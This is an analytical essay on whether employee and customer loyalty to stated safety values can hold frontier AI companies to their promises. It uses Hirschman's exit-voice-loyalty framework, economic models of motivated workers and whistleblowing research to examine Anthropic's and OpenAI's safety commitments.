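# Can employee and user loyalty to stated values discipline AI companies' safety behavior?

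## Exit, voice and loyalty, and what AI companies have promised

Frontier AI companies, the handful of firms that train the most capable general AI models, publish safety promises that state when they would hold a model back, which uses they will refuse to support and what purposes their directors must serve. These stated values rarely bind the companies in court, and the companies can rewrite most of them at will. But employees with rare skills can put pressure on the companies by objecting or resigning, and users can do so by complaining or taking their money elsewhere.

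Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported one executive's reasoning that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

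Suppose some of Anthropic's staff had joined, and some of its users had subscribed, because they believed the promise. Could they have made the company keep it? Their belief might discipline the company, making it act more safely than it otherwise would because it would lose staff, customers or reputation by breaking its word. It might also shield the company, since people who trust a firm may forgive it a broken promise that they would hold against a rival.

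### How an organization learns that it is getting worse

The vocabulary for this question comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman observed that any organization slips from time to time, often through mere inattention, and that many could recover if their managers noticed soon enough. Managers find out when customers stop buying or members quit, which he called exit, or when people complain and try to change things, which he called voice.

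Exit reduces revenue, so managers notice it, but they may not know why customers left. Lowenstein (2025) illustrates this with a restaurant. A diner who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked has made a clear complaint, even if she ignores it. A diner who never comes back might have left over the hamburger or something else. Similarly, a cancelled AI subscription doesn't show whether the customer left over safety.

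Hirschman assumed that exit is usually easy, while voice takes time and effort and may achieve nothing, so people tend to leave when they easily can. Those who care most about quality often leave first, and they would also have complained most forcefully. His example was the Nigerian railway, which ran badly even though trucks competed with it for long-distance freight. The state covered the railway's losses, so its managers hardly felt the missing revenue when the most demanding shippers moved to trucks. Competition made it easier for the railway to stay bad because it drew away the customers most able to press the managers to improve.

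He described a second trap, in which all the firms in an industry share a fault. Unhappy customers move from one firm to another, each firm gains about as many as it loses, and managers learn nothing from the departures. The same could happen in AI, because a user who leaves one company over safety will probably sign up with another under the same competitive pressure.

Loyalty is Hirschman's name for the attachment that makes a person stay when leaving would otherwise be attractive. Its usefulness, for him, lies in delay. Loyal members put up with a decline for a while because they expect that they, or somebody, can put it right. That keeps the most quality-conscious people inside long enough for voice to work. (He also described members who stay in order to prevent something worse, which is a less comfortable case.)

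Delaying exit helps only up to a point, because managers can safely ignore complaints from people they believe will never leave. Hirschman saw a tension here, since being able to leave makes people less willing to use voice but makes their voice more effective. An engineer who has offers from two rivals but would much rather stay is close to the ideal complainer, while one who has told everybody she would never work anywhere else can expect little more than a polite hearing. Hirschman placed the boycott on the border between exit and voice, because boycotting customers leave but promise to return if the firm changes.

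### How well the framework has held up

Researchers have had trouble confirming Hirschman's scheme. Dowding, John and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, reviewed the work that had built on it and called the results "somewhat disappointing" given the quality of the original insight. They argued that this was because exit, voice and loyalty each cover several different things, and researchers cannot derive testable hypotheses until they separate them.

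In 2008 Dowding and John, in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, ran such a test on British public services. They surveyed 4,067 internet users and split exit into moving house, switching to a private provider and switching between public providers, but did not test the last. They split voice into private complaint, voting and collective action such as petitions and demonstrations. Dissatisfied people complained more, but people who planned to leave voted less. Among those very likely to move house, 63% had voted in local elections, compared with 81% of those very unlikely to move. The link held after controlling for income, education and age, which could otherwise have explained it because young people move more and vote less.

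Other results fit Hirschman's theory less well. When Dowding and John modelled exit and collective action together, they found no trade-off. People planning to move to a different council area complained more than those moving within their own, perhaps because some people are generally active and do both. Under Hirschman's theory, people who want to leave but cannot afford to should complain most. That pattern appeared for schools in the simple comparisons and for health care only in the regressions. Dowding and John describe the effects as not large. Their evidence also comes from a one-off survey about services such as schools and rubbish collection, a very different setting from a research laboratory where a single resignation can make the news. The survey supports using Hirschman's categories to decide what to ask, but it gives little basis for predicting the answers.

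Dowding and John also repeat the earlier review's criticisms that Hirschman neglected public goods and time. The first is somewhat unfair, since a good part of his book is about goods and evils that nobody can fully leave. But it applies strongly here. Unlike a customer who stops eating at a bad restaurant, an engineer who resigns over a dangerous model still has to live with the effects of its release. Time matters because people learn from experience. Those whose complaints achieved nothing should be more willing to leave next time, and those who left and found nothing better should be more willing to complain. A staff petition therefore has a different meaning at a company that gave way to the last one than at a company that ignored it.

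### What the companies have promised, and who can enforce it

AI companies make their broadest promises in charters and statements of principle. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as the trigger, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. The charter names nobody who could hold OpenAI to this promise, and OpenAI would itself decide whether a rival counted as value-aligned. The charter also uses legal language in stating that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but humanity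 has no way to sue to enforce that duty.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. The principles omit the charter's promise to stand aside for a safer rival, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. Altman does not mention the charter, so it is unclear whether that promise still holds. He pledges to be open about when, how and why the principles change, but only OpenAI can enforce that pledge too.

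Safety frameworks are more detailed, tying specific precautions to specific model abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's framework once contained the pause pledge, and Anthropic (2026) called the framework "voluntary" when announcing the February rewrite. The new version replaces the old trigger with a commitment to publish a roadmap of safety goals and reports that quantify the risk from the company's models. Anthropic's (2026) changelog lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026.

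Most of the enforcement happens inside Anthropic. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with the power to choose some of the company's directors, can request external review of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Employees have a channel for reporting suspected breaches, though their protection if they use it depends partly on whistleblower law. Otherwise Anthropic assesses its own compliance. In October 2024 it disclosed, to its credit voluntarily, that it had finished one round of model tests three days later than its three-month interval allowed, and it then lengthened the interval to six months. The roadmap goals are at least specific enough to check. Anthropic set itself a January 2027 target for finishing an automated system that finds ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, and by its own assessment, recorded in *Frontier Safety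 Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished the system in October 2026.

Safety frameworks do have one outside enforcer. According to GovAI, they have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The Californian act, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. However, a company has to follow only the version it has most recently published. Anthropic removed its pause pledge nearly two months after SB 53 took effect, and the act requires a company that makes such a change only to publish the new text and justify it.

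Use restrictions are promises about what a company will let its customers do. In its charter, OpenAI promises to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". In his 2026 principles, Altman accepts a duty to minimize harm, but he also offers users "very broad latitude" and expects to relax constraints as evidence comes in. A company enforces such restrictions by refusing requests or closing accounts, but hardly anyone can hold the company to them. When a restriction is in a contract, the other party is the customer it restrains, who has little reason to insist on it.

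Anthropic's corporate form looks like the most legally binding of these promises. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' returns. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike that balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, stock worth $2 million if that is less. Employees who together hold enough shares could sue as owners, but users have no such claim.

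### Judging whether a protest worked

Companies answer protests in ways that differ a great deal in value, and a ladder of four outcomes keeps them apart:

1. Acknowledgement: the company replies to its critics or admits that they have a point.
2. Stated concession: it says publicly that it will do something differently.
3. Changed practice: it does something differently, for instance by holding back a release or turning down a contract.
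4. Lasting change: the new practice is still in place a year later, or has held after the company's incentives turned against it.

In April 2026, Anthropic revised two passages of its rewritten safety policy after readers said some of the language was unclear. One revision spelled out that the company remained free to pause development whenever it thought fit. Anthropic said that neither revision significantly changed the substance. The readers obtained only an acknowledgement, an outcome that is easy to overrate because the published policy did change in response to them.

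The pause pledge shows why we should judge whether a change is lasting by the incentives it has withstood as well as by its age. The pledge stood for 29 months, long enough to seem durable, but by the executive's account it was dropped when competition made it harder to keep. However old a promise is, it remains untested until keeping it conflicts with the company's interests. Changes that companies made during 2026 are too recent to judge by age, so they count as lasting only if they have already held against some contrary pressure.

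It is harder to show that the protest caused the change, rather than only preceded it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that he could extend the delay in January. By then the company faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates it had once counted as its closest allies, according to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Four months earlier, senior staff at the largest AI companies had signed an open letter calling for slower development (ABC7, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

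The sequence of events proves very little. The letter asked the US government for a slower pace across the industry, whereas Anthropic delayed one model by six weeks. ABC7 presented the letter as following an extensive security incident at OpenAI. Such an incident could have alarmed both engineers and executives, so it may have prompted the letter and the delay independently. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported the company's explanation that safety and security measures had to keep up with development. That may be the full explanation. Anthropic also had a political reason to show restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation that same month, along with the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. Nolan also reported that the company's shares rose on the news,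 so caution may have cost it less than one would expect.

The claim that protest changed a company's behavior would be stronger if the company did the specific thing protesters demanded, soon after they demanded it and to its own disadvantage. It would also be stronger if a rival under the same outside pressure, but with a quiet workforce, carried on as before. Internal documents would be better evidence than public statements, because executives have reasons both to flatter their staff by crediting them and to deny that protest works.

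Researchers can also underestimate how much employees discipline a company, because Hirschman's threat of exit can work before anyone leaves. If executives expect a decision to cause many resignations, they may never propose it, and then there is no petition, resignation or reversal to count. Public protests are the easiest evidence to collect, but they don't capture this kind of discipline.

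## The case that committed employees and users keep companies to their word

A company that hires people because they believe in its safety promises may lose them if it breaks those promises. On the most hopeful view of loyalty, this risk gives the promises force without a court. Believers accept lower pay than they could get elsewhere, or choose the company over a rival that pays just as well, and the company comes to depend on them. Breaking its word would then raise its wage bill and drive staff away. Executives who foresee this keep the promises, and a record of kept promises attracts more believers. Customers who chose the company for its principles add to the pressure.

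### Safety as a way to recruit

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to keep powerful future AI systems under control. He resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and later that month joined Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, pointed out that his new job sounded almost identical to his old one. Experienced researchers could reportedly get packages of up to $10 million at the time, and Lazzaro took Leike's move as a sign that they might start to choose employers for their safety records as well as pay. Some may do so out of self-interest, since engineers at a reckless company could fear being blamed for any harm its systems do.

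One senior researcher's move is weak evidence, and the prospect of losing the team's two leaders did not make OpenAI keep its word. According to Lazzaro, OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised, and it disbanded the team when the leaders left.

Years earlier, Amodei had left his job as a vice president of research at OpenAI for Anthropic, partly because he thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety (Fortune, 2026). At Anthropic he has made recruitment part of a strategy he calls the "race to the top". His main example, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Anthropic put one of its first teams on it. The work had no commercial use for three or four years, but it still attracted recruits, and Amodei asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why they had chosen Anthropic.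 He says interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere. Anthropic lost an advantage and had to find something new to offer recruits, but Amodei was content with that because he wanted to "bid up the importance of doing the right thing".

Anthropic published the first safety framework partly to set an example, according to Fortune (2025), and Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies followed within a few months. He added, before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, that the company's own commitments "have held up pretty well".

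Amodei is describing his own company's influence, so his account deserves some skepticism. He also acknowledges that some rivals copied Anthropic because they were afraid of looking irresponsible, so recruits would be only part of the explanation. Even if his account is accurate, in the interpretability example companies only added a kind of research. A new team requires salaries and computing time, but it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model. The pause pledge could have stopped a release, but Anthropic gave it up. Pressure from recruits may be better at getting companies to do extra safety work than at getting them to forgo something.

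### Why believers make a promise expensive to break

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models organizations whose staff care about the mission. An employer needs a worker for a project, and hard work makes the project more likely to succeed. The employer can't observe effort, so it can only offer a bonus, b, for success. Success is worth π to the employer and, apart from pay, θ to a worker who shares the mission. For a worker who cares only about money, θ is zero.

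In the model the worker's effort equals b + θ. Belief and bonuses do the same job, so the employer can pay a believer a smaller bonus. How much smaller depends on what the worker could get elsewhere. For a worker with good alternatives, the best bonus is

b = √(2(u − w)) − θ

where u is the value of the worker's best alternative and w is a fixed basic wage. The employer pays the market rate minus a discount for belief. A sought-after AI researcher is in roughly this position. If the employer abandons the mission and θ falls to zero, the bonus has to go up by the whole of the old θ or the worker leaves.

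When the worker's alternatives are poorer and success is worth more to the employer (π) than to the worker (θ), the best bonus is (π − θ)/2. The employer's expected profit is then (π + θ)²/4, less the basic wage. In an invented example, success is worth 0.6 to the employer and 0.2 to the worker, which gives a profit of 0.16 before the basic wage. If dropping the mission raised the employer's value to 0.7 but cut the worker's to zero, profit would fall to about 0.12, because the worker would make less effort and the employer would pay a larger bonus. Besley and Ghatak use this result to explain why public bureaucracies resist reforms that make financial sense, and the same resistance would protect a safety promise.

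Besley and Ghatak also argue that an employer will struggle to recruit people who believe in its mission if they expect it to later divert that mission. If this "mission drift" comes as a surprise, the believers it already employs will become less motivated. Besley and Ghatak see this as a reason to have a leader who personally cares about the mission and a board of trustees to guard it, much as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to do.

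A company's promise attracts believers most strongly when it is expensive to keep. Henderson and Van den Steen (2015), in *Why Do Firms Have "Purpose"?*, developed a theory in which a social purpose can raise a firm's profits. People who value the purpose work harder for lower pay because working there supports their reputation and their sense of who they are. The purpose must cost the firm money, because otherwise any firm could adopt it and working for one would be little evidence of a person's values. By that reasoning, a pledge to pause development should impress recruits far more than a pledge to hold safety seminars, but a company would also gain more by breaking the pledge to pause.

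The theory needs employers and workers to find each other, and Besley and Ghatak assume that each can see what the other cares about. Anthropic tries to find out through a culture interview. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. An applicant who wants the job can guess the right answer, and Axios also mentions candidates who spend thousands of dollars on interview coaching. Workers, in turn, have difficulty telling a sincere company from one that only sounds sincere. In the model of *Organizational Higher Purpose, Employee Effort, and Firm Financial Performance*, all employees care about purpose, but if they can't tell which firms do and every firm pays the same wage, the firms that care only about profit always do better financially.

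A company can also recover over time from breaking a promise. Besley and Ghatak note that morale falls when an organization changes its mission, but that the effect can disappear as it recruits people who suit the new one. A fast-growing company can do this without dismissing anyone. Fortune reported that Anthropic had 2,500 employees by the time it filed to go public in 2026, and that Amodei told an interviewer he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on its culture. A source told Axios that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. If he is right to worry, the share of staff who would leave over a broken promise may be shrinking even while Anthropic keeps its promises.

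### What workers gave up in two experiments

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) ran two experiments to test whether people accept less money from an employer they think well of. The participants thought they were simply applying for work.

In the first, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Workers stated the lowest payment they would accept, up to 30 cents, for a one-minute job interpreting an image. The company then made a random offer, and anyone who had asked for more got no job, so nobody gained by exaggerating. Most of the 434 workers had first read about the company's charitable giving, while a control group had not. The control group asked for 15.8 cents on average and the others for 14.0. Using a regression, Burbano estimated the reduction at about 12%, which was only marginally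 significant. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect ratings. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message lowered what they asked for by about 6 cents. This is encouraging for the discipline argument because companies most want to keep their best workers.

The second experiment used larger sums. A real start-up advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a marketplace for freelancers, and 79 applicants bid. Those who had read that the company aimed to have a positive impact on the community and the environment bid $73.10 on average, 44% less than the $130.59 average for the rest. The estimate is rough. More of the control group lived in the United States, and although the gap remained after adjusting for location and experience, dropping the most extreme bids reduced it to around $30. The message also promised excellent service to customers,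 and Burbano could not separate the effect of that promise from that of the rest of the message.

A freelancer bidding for a hundred dollars' worth of data entry is in a very different position from a researcher choosing between AI laboratories. Candidates for AI jobs seem to expect very good pay whatever they believe, and Axios found no sign that Anthropic, which makes one offer and does not negotiate, pays less to people who believe in the company. At the frontier companies, belief probably has more effect on which generous offer a person accepts than on how generous the offer has to be. Burbano also did not test what workers do when an employer breaks its word, which matters most here.

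The Elance result also fits poorly with Henderson and Van den Steen's argument, because the start-up had only stated an intention and had spent nothing, yet applicants still asked for much less. In Burbano's follow-up survey of the Mechanical Turk workers, those who took the charitable giving as a sign that the employer was trustworthy asked for about 3 cents less than those who didn't, so the discount may have come more from an expectation of fair treatment than from altruism. If so, a broken safety promise could upset even employees who care little about safety, because a company that misleads the public might mislead them too. But it would also mean that a company can get the discount just by stating good intentions.

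Burbano compares these workers to consumers, who will pay more for products tied to charitable donations. AI companies also sell partly on their stated values. A Fortune profile of Anthropic as "the AI company for business" used the heading "Safety leads to sales". Customers drawn by those values give a company a second reason to keep its word, alongside its employees.

### When keeping the promise pays

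These costs have to outweigh whatever the company would gain by breaking the promise. As a rough formula, a promise holds when

p × (n × c + R) > G

Here p is the chance that people notice the breach, n is the number of employees who would leave over it, and c is the cost to the company of each departure. R is the cost in lost sales and reputation, including any extra pay that remaining and future staff would demand. G is the gain from the breach.

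Suppose, using invented figures, that p is 0.5, n is 40, c is $10 million and R is $300 million. The departures would cost the company $400 million, and adding R brings the total to $700 million. With a 50% chance of discovery, the expected cost of breaking a promise is $350 million. The company would therefore keep a promise that it could gain $200 million by breaking. It would break one for a gain of $1 billion, even if discovery were certain, because the gain would exceed the full $700 million cost.

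If secrecy lowers p to 0.2, the expected cost drops to $140 million and the company breaks the $200 million promise as well. Committed employees also make breaches harder to hide, because they are more likely than outsiders to notice one and more likely than indifferent colleagues to mention it.

The formula may also explain why interpretability teams spread while the pause pledge didn't last. Cutting a research team saves a modest amount, so even a small threat of departures can protect it. A company that pauses while rivals go ahead could lose its place in the market. In a February 2026 interview that Fortune quoted, Amodei said that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. Later that year, a funding round valued the company at $965 billion. At that valuation, a breach that raised the company's value by 0.1% would be worth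 $965 million. With the other invented figures unchanged, it would take 164 departures to outweigh that gain. A more valuable company also has more to lose, so c and R would probably grow as well, but forty resignations seem a much weaker deterrent at this scale.

Keeping a promise can pay for itself. Anthropic lost government contracts when it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, but its Claude app then rose to the top of the American download charts. Axios concluded that it was unclear whether the refusal had cost the company any revenue. A company that expects users to respond this way has less to gain from breaking its word.

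How many employees would leave depends on where they could go. Leike could leave OpenAI for a company that he thought took safety more seriously. An Anthropic researcher who lost faith when the company dropped its pause pledge had no obvious alternative of that kind, since by Anthropic's own account its competitors were racing ahead. The race to the top therefore reinforces itself while it lasts, because each company that improves gives its rivals' employees somewhere to go. It can also reverse, because each company that lowers its standards makes the others slightly less likely to lose employees if they do the same.

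### How a petition works before anyone leaves

Executives have to guess n, the number of employees who would leave. Suppose they expect only five to go. The expected cost of the breach is then $175 million, less than the $200 million gain, so they plan to go ahead. Then 400 employees sign a petition against the plan. The executives estimate that one signer in ten would leave, which raises n to 40 and the expected cost to $350 million, and they drop the plan. Nobody has resigned, and the employees may be no angrier than they were a week earlier, but the petition has corrected an underestimate that would have led to a breach expensive for everyone.

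A petition can also change the other numbers. If it reaches the press, as the Google employees' petition against the Pentagon's Project Maven did in 2018, it draws customers' attention to a decision they might have missed. If the petition made discovery certain, the expected cost would reach $350 million even with five departures. Signers also find out about one another, and someone who would never resign alone may resign with forty colleagues.

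But signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and executives know it. They will take named signatures more seriously than anonymous ones. A petition can also backfire. If executives feared forty departures and only fifteen people sign, they learn that the plan is less risky than they thought. And if the plan is worth $1 billion, even knowing that forty people would probably leave would not stop them.

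### Whether believers are simply easier to exploit

A company could announce a noble purpose to get cheap labor and extra work, and still do as it liked. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a worker who values success more than the employer does, and has poor alternatives, gets no bonus. In later experiments, reported in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, Burbano (2019) found that a message about an employer's charitable giving made gig workers more willing to do extra work, and that the most public-spirited workers responded most.

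Defenders of the discipline argument can answer that a company saves on wages only as long as its workers believe in it. If the Elance applicants who bid $73.10 had stopped believing in the start-up and asked the control group's price, their pay would have had to rise by 79%. Even underpaid workers can therefore have leverage over an employer, because a company that has saved more by hiring believers has more to lose when they change their minds.

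The argument is strongest for people who can easily leave. A researcher whom rivals would pay millions has somewhere better to go, but the model's unpaid enthusiasts do not. The argument is weaker for the many other employees whose skills are less scarce, and who may well work harder for a mission without gaining any influence over it. It also assumes that believers will recognize a breach and think worse of the company for it. If they accept the company's explanation and go on trusting it, the company keeps both the discount it gets from their loyalty and whatever it gained by breaking its word.

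## The case that loyalty protects companies from scrutiny

Employees who believe in a company's mission may respond to a broken promise by staying to limit the damage. Hirschman expected this in organizations that can also harm people outside them. For example, parents who move their children from a declining public school to a private one still live among the people the public school educates. If they realize that leaving will make the school worse, they may keep their children there and fight to improve it.

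### Staying to prevent something worse

In Hirschman's account, members who stay in an organization to limit its harm find it harder to leave as it deteriorates, because there is more harm to prevent. Suppose an AI company is likely to do 100 units of harm, and a safety engineer can prevent 2% of it by working there instead of campaigning from outside. Staying then prevents 2 units. If the company becomes ten times as dangerous and managers listen to her half as much, staying prevents 1% of 1,000 units, or 10. Her reason for staying is five times as strong, although she has lost half her influence.

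The arithmetic is sound, but she has to estimate r herself, and her salary, her friends at work and her shares all give her reasons to estimate it generously. Hirschman thought that people mostly reason this way after the fact, to excuse not having left sooner. But he saw some merit in the reasoning when it came to the most powerful states, because they could cause an ultimate disaster. He argued that it was better for a few sensible officials to keep their objections to themselves and still have influence when the crisis came. Leaders of several AI companies have warned that their technology could do harm on that scale, so their staff can offer the same defense, but it works only if they eventually speak up.

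Hirschman also described how this can go wrong, using the example of the Johnson administration during the Vietnam War. Several senior officials had doubts about the war, yet none resigned in public protest. Drawing on an account by James Thomson, a former White House official, Hirschman explained how the administration domesticated its doubters. George Ball, the under secretary of state, became the official devil's advocate, and colleagues invited him to argue against each escalation. This let Ball feel he had done his duty and let his colleagues feel they had heard the other side, while the war continued. His arguments were easy to discount because everyone knew in advance what he would say. A safety team is in much the same position if it writes a critical memo before every release and each release still goes ahead on schedule.

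AI companies can argue that if a careful company stops, a less careful one will take the lead. An Anthropic executive gave a reason of this kind for dropping the company's pause pledge in February 2026. An employee can tell herself that somebody less careful would take her job. Either claim may be true, but an employee can use them together to justify staying through almost anything, because some rival nearly always looks worse and she may know little about how careful other companies are.

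If Hirschman is right, the number of people who would leave can shrink as the breaches become more dangerous. That would weaken the argument that loyalty disciplines companies, because executives who understand this would have less to fear from the employees who care most about safety.

Once people who are loyal to a company's stated values have decided to stay, their loyalty can shield it from scrutiny in four ways. They may excuse what the company does, or raise their complaints only internally. Outsiders may trust the company because they admire the people who work there. And a good reputation on one issue may hide bad conduct on another.

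### Excusing the company, or cheating for it

Employees sometimes lie to placate customers, sell unsafe products or shred documents because they think it will help their employer. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, expected this to be more common among people who identify strongly with their employer. In their two field studies, the link depended on how strongly employees believed that people should repay good treatment. Those who strongly believed this were more likely to act unethically for the company if they also identified with it.

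*Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, an account from BYU, where Bingham taught, describes a survey of hundreds of anonymous workers whose result surprised the researchers. In one of their hypothetical cases, a community activist works for a manufacturer that prides itself on its social programs. Her belief in the mission did not seem to be enough to make her cut corners on the company's behalf, as the researchers had thought it might. She also had to feel that the company had treated her well and that she owed it something.

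If that pattern holds at AI companies, generous treatment is more of a worry than a safety mission. An engineer with a very large pay package and a kind manager may feel indebted for reasons unrelated to safety. But surveys like these can show only that the attitudes and the misconduct are correlated. People who have already bent a rule for their employer might talk themselves into greater loyalty afterwards.

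*The role of self-interest in unethical pro-organizational behavior* (2024), a later review that combined the results of many studies, casts doubt on how much of this behavior comes from loyalty. Unethical acts for the company had an average correlation of .33 with measures of self-interest (about 11% shared variation), but only .09 with measures of prosocial motives (less than 1%). Many people who act unethically for the company may therefore be motivated mostly by self-interest.

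Personal loyalty and financial interest are hard to separate at an AI company, because employees who own shares gain when the company does well. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023 unless its board reinstated Altman, and they had both a leader and a lot of money to protect. Which motive is stronger may matter little to an outsider trying to hold a company to its word, since either gives staff a reason to defend the company. It matters more for the remedy, because a company could reduce the financial motive by changing how it pays people, but that would do little about gratitude or affection.

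Excusing a breach is also much easier than committing one. An engineer who would never shred a document may still accept a weak explanation for a skipped safety test, particularly from a manager she likes. Umphress and colleagues studied active misconduct, so their results don't show how often employees excuse breaches.

### Complaints that stay inside

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organization. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, treated the decision to blow the whistle as a conflict between fairness and loyalty, both of which most people value. Fairness means holding all wrongdoers to the same rules, while loyalty means giving one's own group special treatment.

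In the first of five online studies, 83 people answered questions about whether they valued fairness or loyalty more. They then rated how likely they would be to report seven offenses, from stealing $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, if the culprit were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a relative. Those who valued fairness more were more willing to report, though the correlation was modest (.28).

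To test whether the preference affects the decision, Waytz and colleagues had 142 people write short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. On a seven-point scale, willingness to report averaged 4.98 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. They then repeated the experiment with 151 people, presenting the essays and the questions as separate studies to make participants less likely to guess the purpose. The gap was smaller, with averages of 4.67 and 4.30. In the first version, the essays made almost no difference to willingness to report a stranger but a difference of nearly 0.9 points for a relative.

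Another 135 people recalled a real occasion when they had either reported someone they knew or decided not to. Those who had reported someone rated fairness 8.0 out of 10 as a reason for their decision and loyalty 4.7, while those who had kept quiet rated fairness 4.5 and loyalty 7.6. This is the least persuasive of the five studies, because people who kept quiet could flatter themselves by remembering loyalty as the reason.

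The last study tested whether people would report someone. Waytz and colleagues asked 157 Mechanical Turk workers to write about either fairness or loyalty among their fellow workers. They then showed them a poor piece of typing, supposedly by the previous participant, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale whether that person had broken the rules and should be blocked from future studies. The fairness group averaged 4.36 and the loyalty group 3.72.

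The experiments had no group that wrote about a neutral subject, so the loyalty essays may have discouraged reporting or the fairness essays may have encouraged it. The loyalty was also mainly to friends, relatives and fellow workers, whereas an AI company benefits from loyalty to itself or its leaders. Participants risked nothing by recommending a block on an anonymous typist, but an engineer who reports a hidden safety failure may lose her job, and she will have thought about it for much longer than it takes to write an essay. We can therefore infer little about AI companies from the size of the effect. It is more plausible that loyalty discourages reporting there too, especially in a small research team, because whistleblowers would often have to expose people they know well.

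Evidence from real workplaces is better suited to the question. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analyzed a 2010 government survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Some 3,770 said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. Of these, 1,764 had reported it to someone with the authority to act and 1,312 had not reported it. The researchers excluded the rest, most of whom had told only friends, family, co-workers or someone unspecified.

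Dungan and colleagues compared these two groups on 14 factors, including fear of reprisal, job satisfaction and the fairness of the agency. Concern for people beyond the workplace had the largest effect. Each extra point on that scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32, while each extra point of loyalty multiplied them by 0.88. For an employee with the average 57% chance of reporting, one more point of concern for others would raise the chance to about 64%, and one more point of loyalty would lower it to about 54%. The loyalty effect is small, and it became only marginally significant when they accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost.

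Defenders of loyalty have a good reply. In the researchers' measure, employees scored high on loyalty if they worried that a report would get someone in trouble, harm the agency's reputation or make them look disloyal, which is closer to fear of betraying people than to devotion to what the agency stands for. The researchers put a statement about being prepared to make "enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency" in the scale for concern for others, because people answered it much as they answered statements about public service. Dungan and colleagues acknowledge that the statement could express either loyalty or concern for others. They did not test it separately, but its place in that scale at least suggests that some devotion to an organization goes along with a willingness to report. They also cite an earlier experiment in which reminding people of their loyalty to a group made them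 say they would be more likely to report unethical behavior in it.

Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) describe whistleblowing as partly a choice between loyalties. They suggest that people may find it easier to report wrongdoing when something reminds them of the wider groups they belong to. OpenAI's charter states a duty to humanity, the widest such group, so an employee who exposed a danger there could reasonably say that she was being loyal to the charter. But the same language can also keep her quiet. If she believes that humanity's future depends on her company winning, she will see damage to its reputation as damage to humanity.

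Of the 1,764 employees in the survey who reported wrongdoing, 1,405 did so only inside their agency, 272 reported it both inside and outside, and 87 reported it only to outsiders, such as a law enforcement official, a member of Congress or a journalist. Loyalty made no detectable difference to where employees reported. They were more likely to report only internally if they considered the agency fair or if it had taught them about their rights as whistleblowers.

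Trust in the employer, then, may do more than loyalty to keep complaints inside. That is good if managers fix the problem, and they usually learn of it sooner than a regulator would. But a company that intended to do nothing would also want complaints kept inside, because outsiders can't tell a workplace with few problems from one whose employees report them only internally. Dungan and colleagues counted an agency's inspector general as an internal channel, though that office is more independent of managers than an ordinary company complaints line. An AI company that persuades its staff to use its own channel could therefore be keeping more from outsiders than a federal agency does.

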